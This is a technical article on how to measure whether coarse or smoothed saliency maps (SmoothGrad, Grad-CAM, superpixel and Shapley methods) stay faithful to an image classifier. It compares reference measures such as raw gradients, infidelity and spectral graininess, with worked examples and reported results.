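# Measuring Whether a Coarser Saliency Map Is Still Faithful to an Image Classifier

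## What makes a saliency map coarse, and what it means for it to be faithful

A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered to an image classifier, a program that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "gazelle". Researchers use these maps to find out why a network produced a label, and sometimes to check whether it relies on something it should ignore. The simplest kind scores each pixel separately, using the gradient of the classifier's output, and tends to look noisy, with bright specks on both the animal and the grass. Coarser maps, which score whole patches or objects, are far easier to read but not necessarily right. A clean highlight over a dog's head may come from a network that recognises dogs by their heads, or from a procedure that would have highlighted the head however the network produced its label.

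### The classifier and its map

An image classifier is a function that takes an image $x$, given as a list of pixel values, and returns a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The class with the highest score becomes the label. An *attribution* is a number that some method gives to a pixel, or to a larger piece of the image, for its contribution to one of those scores. An image's attributions for one class, laid out as a picture, form its *saliency map* for that class. A photograph of a cat beside a dog therefore has one map for "cat" and another for "dog".

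The simplest attribution is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel,

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x},$$

which measures how much the score moves when the pixel changes by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced saliency maps of this kind for deep image networks, and most of the methods below try to improve on how they look.

It is hard to say why gradient saliency maps look like noise. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved in a straight line from one image towards a copy with too little added noise for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivative at a single pixel fluctuated sharply. They concluded that the gradient at any one point is less meaningful than an average over nearby points. They also left open the possibility that the scattered pixels really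 are central to the network's decision.

Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) smoothed its maps but still called it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, lean towards the view that it does. Most image networks use ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero and so give the network's function sharp corners, and such networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. If they are right, a method that removes the noise also removes some of what the map should show about the model.

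### Five ways a map becomes coarse

A saliency map is *coarse* if its values cannot vary freely from pixel to pixel. The five common ways of making a map coarse affect the information in it quite differently.

SmoothGrad, the 2017 method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big).$$

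"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image. It reports little visible change beyond about 50 copies, and that the maps looked good with noise at 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. Each pixel keeps its own score, and the averaging removes only differences between scores that do not persist when noise is added.

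Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a year earlier, works on an internal layer instead. A convolutional network passes an image through layers whose grids of numbers, called feature maps, shrink as the layers get deeper. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer, weights each feature map $A^k$ by the average gradient $\alpha_k^c$ of the class score with respect to its cells, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part:

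$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

For the older networks VGG and AlexNet, the result is a 14×14 grid. ResNet-50, a later and very common network, halves the resolution five times, so a 224×224 photograph ends as a 7×7 grid. Software then stretches those 49 numbers over 50,176 pixels, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly from one cell to the next. Any gradation inside a cell comes from the interpolation and carries no information about the network. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) also objects that bilinear interpolation ignores how each cell's receptive field, the part of the input that its value depends on, lies over the pixels.

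The third way to make a map coarser is to blur a finished one, which replaces each pixel's score with a weighted average of its neighbours' scores. Blurring doesn't run the classifier again, so it adds no information about the classifier. "Smoothing" can mean blurring or SmoothGrad, which averages each pixel's scores across altered versions of the input instead of mixing the scores of different pixels.

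The remaining two routes use *grouping*, which means giving all the pixels in a *region* the same score. A region can be a square patch, a segmented object part, or a *superpixel*, which is a group of adjacent pixels with similar colour or texture. Algorithms such as SLIC, which clusters pixels by colour and position, find superpixels without using the classifier. There are two ways to compute a region's score.

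One is to average pixel scores. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, do this in its plainest form: they compute the gradient and replace each pixel's value with the mean over its superpixel. XRAI, from Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, starts from a different pixel score, Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the real image:

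$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the class score, and the attributions sum to the difference in $F$ between the image and the baseline. A black pixel always gets zero attribution with a black baseline, however important it is, so XRAI uses both a black and a white baseline. It cuts the image into overlapping segments at six scales, then repeatedly adds the segment with the most attribution per unit of area and ranks the segments in the order it adds them.

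Kapishnikov and colleagues had reason to trust attributions summed over a region more than those of single pixels. They built toy functions of two pixels in which any small change to either pixel ruined the score, yet Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of the two an attribution of zero. On real photographs, they observed that regions were more reliable. XRAI computes its region scores entirely from pixel scores and never hides a region from the classifier, although Gong and colleagues list it among methods that evaluate masks.

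The fifth route does hide regions. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of the image and recorded how the output changed, a procedure now called occlusion. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which hides many superpixels at once. LIME makes many altered images, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, runs the classifier on all of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels were present. The fit gives more weight to altered images closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

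The Shapley value is a third way of scoring regions by hiding them. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are regions and the payoff is the class score. Suppose an image has two regions, a head and a body. The score is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.5 with only the head visible, 0.3 with only the body visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing the head adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. Revealing the body adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, which equals the rise in score from 0.1 to 0.9.

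Occlusion gives different numbers for the same image. Hiding the head lowers the score by 0.6 and hiding the body lowers it by 0.4. Together these drops exceed the whole rise, because each region adds more to the score when the other is visible. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of regions, so in practice people estimate Shapley values from samples. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) grouped six existing explanation methods into one family of additive attributions and proposed a Shapley-based measure, SHAP, as the quantity that various methods approximate.

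Most of these ideas were still in use in 2025 and 2026. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents the raw gradient map as noisy, then Grad-CAM as coarse. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) introduces a new method related to Grad-CAM and compares it with older ones. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to a working application. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses SmoothGrad for denoising, again with about 50 copies, and *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) uses Shapley values.

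Region scoring has become a search problem. In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide each ImageNet photograph into 64 superpixels and look for the small set that best sustains the prediction. They start from larger clusters of superpixels to make the early search more stable, but acknowledge that a cluster can merge object parts, background and redundant material. There is less recent work on XRAI and LIME. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) applied XRAI to phone screens and warned that summarising by region may leave out important details. Gong and colleagues (2024) used both methods for comparison.

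### Faithful, plausible, stable, simple

*Faithfulness* is agreement between a map and the model's actual behaviour. The standard discussion comes from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. It adds that this process has no formal definition, so researchers each test a property they expect a good explanation to have. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as assessed through different proxies, whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

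Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information and will fail on some input. They would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Coarse maps need this graded approach because a 7×7 grid always omits something, and an evaluation should measure how much the omitted information affected the classifier's output.

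People often use three other properties as substitutes for faithfulness. One is *plausibility*, which is how sensible a map looks to a person. If a classifier recognises dogs by the lawn they usually stand on, a map that outlines the dog is plausible but wrong about what the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of a map's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the map.

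By that standard, the original case for SmoothGrad supported its plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare with, so they inspected 200 images by eye and preferred maps whose highlights fell on the object and stayed off the background. This is good evidence that people find the maps clearer, but the same preference would have counted against a correct map of the lawn classifier.

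*Stability* is how little a map changes when someone slightly alters the input or retrains the model. A map that is the same grey for every image and every network is perfectly stable but contains no information about any of them. Some researchers still treat instability as evidence of unfaithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this to the assumption that when a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, it does so for similar reasons. If that assumption holds, a map that changes a lot between near-identical inputs with near-identical outputs is suspect, but a stable map may still be unfaithful.

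Retraining is an even weaker test. Gong and colleagues compared maps from networks trained on separate sets of images and found the superpixel versions much more alike. But two networks can reach the same label in different ways, in which case faithful maps of them should differ. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that variation between trained networks may matter less for debugging, where a map should reflect one specific network.

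*Simplicity* is how little a reader has to take in. LIME trades it against faithfulness explicitly, by choosing the explanation $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the classifier $f$ on altered images near $x$, with $\pi_x$ setting what counts as near, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. For images, $\Omega$ is a cap on the number of superpixels with a non-zero weight, and the published example uses ten. Ribeiro and colleagues give a case in which no setting of the cap helps. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture. A list of ten superpixels is as simple as anyone could wish, and the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain that model.

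### Faithful to what, and at what scale

Measuring agreement requires a *reference* to compare the map with. The three main options are the raw gradient, the change in output when single pixels change, and the change in output when whole regions are removed. All three describe the classifier's actual behaviour, but they can differ for the same pixels.

For example, suppose a region has four white pixels, each with the value 1, and removing a pixel means painting it black, with the value 0. A "capped" classifier's score is 0.3 times the sum of the four values, up to a maximum of 1. A "balanced" classifier's score is 0.5, plus 0.25 times the sum of two of the values, minus 0.25 times the sum of the other two.

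| Reference | Capped classifier | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0 at every pixel | 0.25 at two pixels, −0.25 at two |
| Drop in score when one pixel goes | 0.1 for each pixel | 0.25 for two pixels, −0.25 for two |
| Drop in score when the whole region goes | 1 | 0 |

The capped classifier's gradient is zero at all four pixels in the region, so a blank map matches it perfectly but misses the region's entire effect on the classifier's score. A map that gives the region a value of 1 captures that effect but disagrees with the gradient at every pixel. Averaging the gradient within the region doesn't help, because the mean is also zero. Integrated Gradients does capture the effect, because its path from black to white includes inputs where the classifier's score is still rising. It gives each pixel 0.25, for a total of 1.

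The balanced classifier has the opposite problem, because a region score of 0 is correct for the region but hides four pixels that each matter. Something similar happens in real maps. XRAI leaves out areas with strong pixel attributions when those attributions sum to nearly zero, which Kapishnikov and colleagues present as a strength of the method.

In large images, changing a single pixel may barely affect the classifier's output. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021) reports that the effect of one pixel on the classification is negligible, and so blacks out rings five pixels wide instead. Many measures therefore let the user choose the size of the change. One is infidelity, the mean squared difference between the output change a map predicts for a perturbation and the change observed. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for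 Explanations* (2019) introduced it, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) still discusses it.

The choice of regions determines what the scores describe. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, make this point about LIME and related methods, where a superpixel's score describes the whole superpixel and no smaller part of it. They also point out that an ordinary image classifier cannot accept an image with a region missing. Some *fill-in*, such as a flat colour or a blur, has to replace the region, and the measured change depends partly on which fill-in is used.

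How faithful Grad-CAM seems can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 photographs and compared each method's maps with the resulting changes in the classifier's score. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254, against 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-level gradient method, and the team concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods. Grad-CAM did do better, but 0.254 is still weak agreement, since 1 would mean an identical ranking.

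Mehrpanah and colleagues took the raw gradient as their reference, which makes it perfectly faithful by definition. As a proxy for what they call the explanation gap, they compared how much fine detail each method's maps contain. Grad-CAM departed furthest from the reference on both pretrained ImageNet networks they tested. The two results are compatible because a map made by masking patches has little detail finer than a patch, so comparison with it hardly penalises Grad-CAM for lacking such detail. The raw gradient varies from one pixel to the next, so the same lack counts as an error when the raw gradient is the reference.

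## What theory says about smoothing

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) proves that averaging a saliency map over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, can make the map more faithful to how the classifier's output changes when the image changes substantially. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) concludes that the same averaging makes a map less faithful to the raw gradient, and increasingly so as the noise grows. The two results are compatible because they measure faithfulness against different references.

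### A two-pixel example

Suppose a classifier has only two pixels, with values $a$ and $b$, and its score is

$$f(a,b) = a + 2b + 0.01\,\sin(1000a).$$

The score rises steadily with both pixels, twice as fast with $b$ as with $a$, and has a small ripple in the $a$ direction. The ripple never moves the score by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. At $a=0$ the gradient is 11 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so the raw map ranks $a$ far above $b$.

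SmoothGrad with a noise level of $\sigma = 0.01$ averages the slope over several waves of the ripple, whose ups and downs cancel. The attribution of $a$ falls to 1, that of $b$ stays at 2, and the ranking reverses. Which map is right depends on how far someone moves the pixel:

| Rise in $a$ | Actual rise in the score | Rise predicted by the raw gradient | Rise predicted by SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
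| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The smoothed map is badly wrong about tiny changes and almost exactly right about large ones.

SmoothGrad also has an exact interpretation. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out, under mild conditions

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big],$$

so the average of the gradients is the gradient of an averaged model, whose score at $x$ is the mean score over noisy copies of $x$. In the example, that averaged model is practically $a + 2b$. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) had objected that nothing guarantees that a smoothed gradient faithfully represents the raw one. The identity makes the objection more precise: a SmoothGrad map describes the averaged model perfectly, and the open question is how much that model resembles the real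 one.

The identity does not hold for versions of SmoothGrad that take absolute values before averaging. In the example, positive and negative slopes for $a$ no longer cancel, so their absolute values average about 6.4 and $a$ still ranks above $b$. Two implementations of SmoothGrad can therefore rank the same pixels in opposite orders.

### Distance from the raw gradient

Ye and Farnia define the *fidelity error* of a smoothed map as its distance from the unsmoothed map in the worst case:

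$$\sup_{S,x,y}\ \mathbb{E}_A\Big[\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}[\mathrm{Sal}_{A(S)}(x+z,y)] - \mathrm{Sal}_{A(S)}(x,y)\,\big\|\Big].$$

Here $A(S)$ is the network that a random training procedure $A$ produces from the training set $S$, and $\mathrm{Sal}$ is its unsmoothed map for image $x$ and class $y$. They prove that for SmoothGrad this error is at most $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of input values and $\Lambda$ is a constant that depends on the size of the network's weights. The bound has this form because noise of level $\sigma$ on each of $m$ values typically moves the image a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, and $\Lambda$ limits how fast the gradient can change along the way. $\sqrt{m}$ is about 388 for a 224×224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 input values, and about 55 for the 32×32 photographs of CIFAR-10, a common test set.

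The upper bound can rise even when the error doesn't. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so smoothing changes nothing at any $\sigma$, but the bound keeps growing. In the two-pixel example, the error levels off at 10 once the noise covers a few waves. The bound also holds only if the gradient changes gradually, and the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the network's corners. For an image right beside a corner, even very weak noise puts the smoothed gradient about halfway between the values on the two sides. No bound that shrinks to zero with $\sigma$ can hold there, so the bound doesn't cover the ReLU-based ResNets in Ye and Farnia's experiments.

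The evidence that the error grows therefore comes from experiments. Ye and Farnia trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, and measured the average distance between smoothed and unsmoothed maps on test images. This distance increased consistently with $\sigma$ on both datasets, for both SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients.

In return, the maps depend less on the accidents of training. Ye and Farnia's *stability error* describes how much replacing a single training example can change a map's expected distance from the average map over all possible training sets. Their bound for SmoothGrad equals the bound for the raw gradient multiplied by

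$$\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(\beta c+1)},$$

where $K$ depends on the weights, $\beta$ limits how abruptly the slope of the training loss can change, and $c$ sets the learning rate. Their introduction describes this as an improvement by a factor of $1/\sigma$, but the exponent is smaller than 1, so the gain is slower than that. If $\beta c$ is 1, for example, halving the bound takes four times the noise.

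Retraining a network for every replaced example would take far too much computation. Ye and Farnia instead split the training data into two separate sets, trained a network on each, and compared the two networks' maps of the same test image. The distance between the maps fell as $\sigma$ rose. Distance alone is a weak test, though, because averaging tends to make maps fainter, and two faint maps are close together even if they highlight different pixels. This fading also inflates the fidelity error, but the added error doesn't matter because anyone who displays a map rescales its brightness.

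Their similarity scores are more informative. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical pictures. Top-k overlap takes the 500 highest-scoring pixels of each map and divides the number in both sets by the number in either. With noise at 15 per cent of the pixel range, SmoothGrad raised the SSIM between the gradient maps of two ResNet-50 networks from 0.163 to 0.227, and the overlap from 0.061 to 0.122. For a single pair of maps, the rise in overlap would mean sharing about 109 of the 500 pixels instead of about 57, so most of the top pixels would still differ.

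The benefit mostly carried over to networks with different designs. The SSIM between maps from ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a transformer, rose from 0.095 to 0.140. The SSIM between Integrated Gradients maps from Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, fell from 0.268 to 0.242, although their top-k overlap more than doubled.

Such scores work poorly on coarse maps like Grad-CAM's. Without smoothing, the Grad-CAM maps of the two separately trained ResNet-50 networks had an SSIM of 0.872 but a top-k overlap of only 0.110. Ye and Farnia attribute the high SSIM to the maps' concentrated, block-like patterns. Two maps that are each flat over most of the picture look alike in most windows, whatever they highlight, so an SSIM of 0.87 is not evidence that two networks rely on the same parts of an image. The top-k overlap, however, can be low even when two maps highlight nearly the same area.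 On a 7×7 grid each cell covers 1,024 pixels, so the top 500 pixels fill about half a cell, and two maps with peaks in neighbouring cells may share almost none of them.

### Counting the fine detail in a map

Mehrpanah and colleagues also take the raw gradient as their reference, but they measure how much fine detail a method removes. They treat the classifier's score as a sum of waves. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency, which is why a ripple of height 0.01 dominated the two-pixel map. Averaging over Gaussian noise acts as a low-pass filter, which shrinks every wave but shrinks high-frequency waves far more than low-frequency ones.

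"Frequency" here can mean either how rapidly the score oscillates as pixel values change or how rapidly the finished map varies from one pixel to the next. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that for images, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other, a network with more very fast oscillations in its score has a grainier gradient map. The result covers only the highest frequencies, and its proof approximates neural networks with simpler kernel models. They advise treating this approximation with caution where its predictions become counterintuitive.

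They summarise a map's graininess as its *expected frequency*,

$$\mathrm{EF}(e) = \int \omega\, S_e(\omega)\, d\omega,$$

where $S_e(\omega)$ is the share of the map's variation that occurs at spatial frequency $\omega$. A speckled map has a high expected frequency, and a map with a few broad patches has a low one. They then define the *explanation gap* as the squared distance between the gradient of the network $f$ and the gradient of $\tilde f$, the smoother substitute model that an explanation method implicitly describes, added up over the data:

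$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f) = \int \big\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla\tilde f(x)\big\|_2^2\,dx.$$

For most methods nobody can write down $\tilde f$, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a proxy, $\Delta\mathrm{EF}$, the absolute difference between the expected frequencies of the raw gradient and the method's map. The values below, multiplied by 10,000, come from a plain convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The smoothed network uses a rounded version of ReLU.

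| Method | EF, ReLU network | ΔEF, ReLU network | EF, smoothed network | ΔEF, smoothed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

How much smoothing changes a map depends heavily on the network. On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad removed about a quarter of the raw gradient's expected frequency, slightly more than Grad-CAM did. On a pretrained ResNet-50, Grad-CAM differs from the raw gradient far more than SmoothGrad does. The raw gradient has an expected frequency of 0.263 there, and Grad-CAM has 0.133 in the published conference version, a gap of 0.130. SmoothGrad's gap is only 0.017 on the ResNet-50 and 0.001 on a vision transformer.

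The zeros in the top row hold by definition, even when the raw gradient poorly predicts the effect of a large change, as in the two-pixel example.

The proxy also does not depend on where the highlights are. For example, the squared distance between the four-pixel rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) is 2, but their variation is spread over the frequencies in the same way, so $\Delta\mathrm{EF}$ is zero. Shifting a highlight from a dog to a cat in the same image would also produce no gap. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, which it is for comparing graininess. Multiplying a map by −1 also leaves the measure unchanged, even though it turns the most important pixel into the least important.

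Integrated Gradients gives a less artificial example. Its attributions can differ greatly from the raw gradient, but its gap is only 0.007 because its maps are about as grainy as the raw gradient. A small $\Delta\mathrm{EF}$ therefore doesn't show that a map agrees with the raw gradient, although a large one is good evidence that it differs.

### Agreement with the classifier's response

Yeh and colleagues tested maps against what the classifier does when the image changes. Their measure, infidelity, is

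$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{T}\Phi(f,x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The vector $I$ lists how much a random perturbation lowers each pixel, and $\Phi$ is the saliency map. The map's predicted drop in score is the sum of each pixel's attribution times the amount that pixel is lowered. The formula compares this prediction with the actual drop.

For the earlier "capped" classifier, the better map depends on the perturbation. If the whole region turns black, Integrated Gradients predicts the drop exactly, while the raw gradient has a squared error of 1. If only one pixel turns black, the raw gradient does better, with a squared error of 0.01 compared with 0.0225 for Integrated Gradients.

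Several familiar saliency maps are optimal for some choice of $I$. Yeh and colleagues prove that for changes to one pixel at a time, the optimal map approaches the raw gradient as the changes shrink to zero. Occlusion is optimal when single pixels are set to zero, and Shapley values are optimal when pixel subsets are chosen at random in a particular way. The raw gradient that Ye and Farnia used as their reference is therefore the optimal map under this measure at the smallest possible scale.

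For larger random perturbations, the best map is itself a kind of smoothed map, a weighted average of Integrated Gradients over the perturbations. It doesn't follow that SmoothGrad's particular average will help, which is the subject of Yeh and colleagues' main theorem. Let $k(x,z)$ be the weight that smoothing gives to a nearby image $z$, and let $\Phi_k$ be the smoothed map. Then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k,f,x) \le \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

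The integral is the average infidelity of the unsmoothed map near $x$. $C_1$ is small if the classifier's response to a perturbation differs little between $x$ and its neighbours, relative to the error of the neighbours' maps in predicting the response at $x$. $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small if those maps err in opposite directions, so that averaging cancels their errors.

Smoothing thus helps if the map fluctuates much more than the classifier's response does. In the two-pixel example, which is an extreme case, the actual response to a change of 0.5 in $a$ hardly varies from place to place, while the gradient's prediction ranges from −4.5 to 5.5. Both constants are below 0.0001, and smoothing removes nearly all the error.

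The theorem gives a usable limit only if $C_1$ is below 1/4, which is stricter than the printed condition $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, because otherwise the denominator $1-2\sqrt{C_1}$ isn't positive. It guarantees an improvement on the average infidelity around $x$ only if $C_2$ is also smaller than that denominator. With $C_1$ at 0.04, $C_2$ has to be below 0.6, and with $C_1$ at 0.16 it has to be below 0.2. Yeh and colleagues say the average infidelity around $x$ is usually very close to the infidelity at $x$ itself.

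Their experiments used MNIST (small handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In one MNIST test, the perturbation replaced the whole digit with a noisy blank image. In the other tests, it removed squares of up to 10×10 pixels for MNIST, 15×15 for CIFAR-10 and 30×30 for ImageNet. For these tests, the gradient map is also multiplied by the pixel values. The last column gives the infidelity of the map that Yeh and colleagues fitted to each test.

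| Test | Raw gradient | With SmoothGrad | Fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noisy blank image | 4.12 | 1.84 | 0.51 |
| MNIST, squares removed | 2.38 | 1.89 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, squares removed | 15.99 | 13.94 | 2.27 |
| ImageNet, squares removed | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Smoothing lowered infidelity in every row. It closed 63 per cent of the gap to the fitted map in the first MNIST test, 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and about 5 per cent on ImageNet. The ImageNet result is a difference of 0.01 in an average over 50 images, so it is weak evidence that smoothing helps on full-sized photographs. Yeh and colleagues multiplied every map by its best constant before scoring it, so the smoothed maps didn't score better simply because they were fainter.

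They also measured *max-sensitivity*, the largest change in a map when the input moves by at most $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{MAX}}(\Phi,f,x,r) = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\big\|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\big\|.$$

Measuring a map's stability cannot replace measuring its faithfulness, but the two properties are connected. Yeh and colleagues prove that if a map changes much more than the classifier's output does around an image, the map's infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. This gives some support for distrusting unstable maps.

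They also prove that a smoothed map's sensitivity is no greater than the unsmoothed map's average sensitivity over nearby inputs. In practice, sensitivity and infidelity don't always improve together. SmoothGrad lowered max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 in the first MNIST test, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered infidelity and left max-sensitivity at 1.15.

Too much smoothing can make a map less faithful, even with this reference. When Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, infidelity first fell and then gradually rose, while max-sensitivity kept falling. Tuning the radius for stability alone would therefore make it wider than the most faithful setting.

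### Which reference fits which question

The raw gradient is the right reference for questions about very small changes. An attacker who can alter each pixel only imperceptibly gains most, at least at first, by following the gradient, including the parts that come from steep ripples in the classifier's output. Anyone looking for this weakness needs to see those ripples, which smoothing would hide. Ye and Farnia similarly recommend high fidelity for debugging a misclassification.

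Most people who look at a saliency map want to know the effect of a larger change, such as whether the classifier would still assign the same label without the dog's head or with a different background. Infidelity is the better reference for them, provided the perturbation resembles the change they care about. A score for removing 10×10 squares doesn't establish what happens when a whole object disappears, and the raw gradient doesn't establish the effect of either change.

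A third use of saliency maps is to learn about the world. Ye and Farnia cite work that used them to find which parts of a retinal photograph relate to anaemia. A pattern that disappears after retraining on other patients is of little use for this, so the right comparison is with the average map over many trained networks. Smoothing may bring a single network's map closer to that average, and the smoothed map's distance from the raw gradient matters less here.

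### Choosing and computing the noise

The noise level determines which of these questions a SmoothGrad map answers. In the two-pixel example, $a$ scores far higher than $b$ at $\sigma = 0.0001$ but lower at $\sigma = 0.01$. Yet people still set the noise level largely by eye. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* chose noise levels of 5 to 20 per cent of the pixel range after looking at sample maps and the advice from 2017.

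Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, trace such reversals to two opposing filters. The gradient amplifies fast oscillations and the noise suppresses them, so the map at each noise level mainly shows an intermediate band of frequencies. They prove that SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients, can give contradictory explanations at different noise levels, and they show ResNet-50 maps that change markedly with $\sigma$.

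They propose two remedies. One chooses the noise level whose filter best matches the classifier's own frequencies. The other, SpectralLens, averages the maps over many noise levels. Both make the result depend less on the user's taste, but the benefit for accuracy is mixed. They scored the maps on ImageNet by deleting pixels in order of importance, where a lower score is better. The usual rule of 10 per cent noise scored 0.157, SpectralLens 0.169 and the matched noise level 0.187. The matched level adapted better to Food101, a set of food photographs.

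Their formula for squared gradients, on which the matching method relies, also fails for some functions. It implies that a fast ripple's contribution fades away as the noise grows. But in the two-pixel example, the average squared slope for $a$ falls from 121 without noise to 51 at $\sigma = 0.01$ and then stays there, because squared slopes cannot cancel each other out. The low-pass account is still sound for ordinary SmoothGrad, which does not square the gradients.

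Computing the average accurately is also difficult. With 50 noisy copies, the smoothed attribution of $a$ in the example has a standard error of about 1, as large as the value itself, and halving that error takes four times as many copies. *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SmoothDiff, which avoids this sampling. It breaks the expected gradient into parts across the network and smooths only the non-linear steps that cause the fluctuations. Hill, McKee and colleagues report a speed-up of more than a hundredfold.

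*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also avoids adding noise repeatedly. Its method, Semantic Pullbacks, uses a direct formula to replace the network's hard on-off decisions with softer ones when computing the map. Users can combine it with SmoothGrad, and one variant that refines the map step by step achieved particularly good infidelity scores. A direct formula is faster and removes sampling error, but the user still has to decide how much smoothing is appropriate for the question.

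### Smoothing the network instead of the map

If the grain in a gradient map comes from the network, another option is to train a network with less of it. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU with SoftPlus,

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(x;\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big),$$

which rounds off ReLU's corner and approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They trained otherwise identical networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two image sizes of Imagenette, with ten random starts each, and the raw gradient's expected frequency rose with $\beta$ on all of them. This is the source of the 0.202 in the table above. At $\beta = 0.9$ the raw gradient is about half as grainy as in the ReLU network and needs no smoothing afterwards.

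Adversarial training has a similar effect. It trains a network on images that an algorithm has slightly altered to cause as much error as possible. Yeh and colleagues show that this tends to penalise *curvature*, the rate at which the gradient changes. A gradient map is perfectly faithful to a model without curvature, because the score then changes in proportion to the pixels. On MNIST, the raw gradient's infidelity was 2.42 for their ordinary network and 0.36 for their adversarially trained one.

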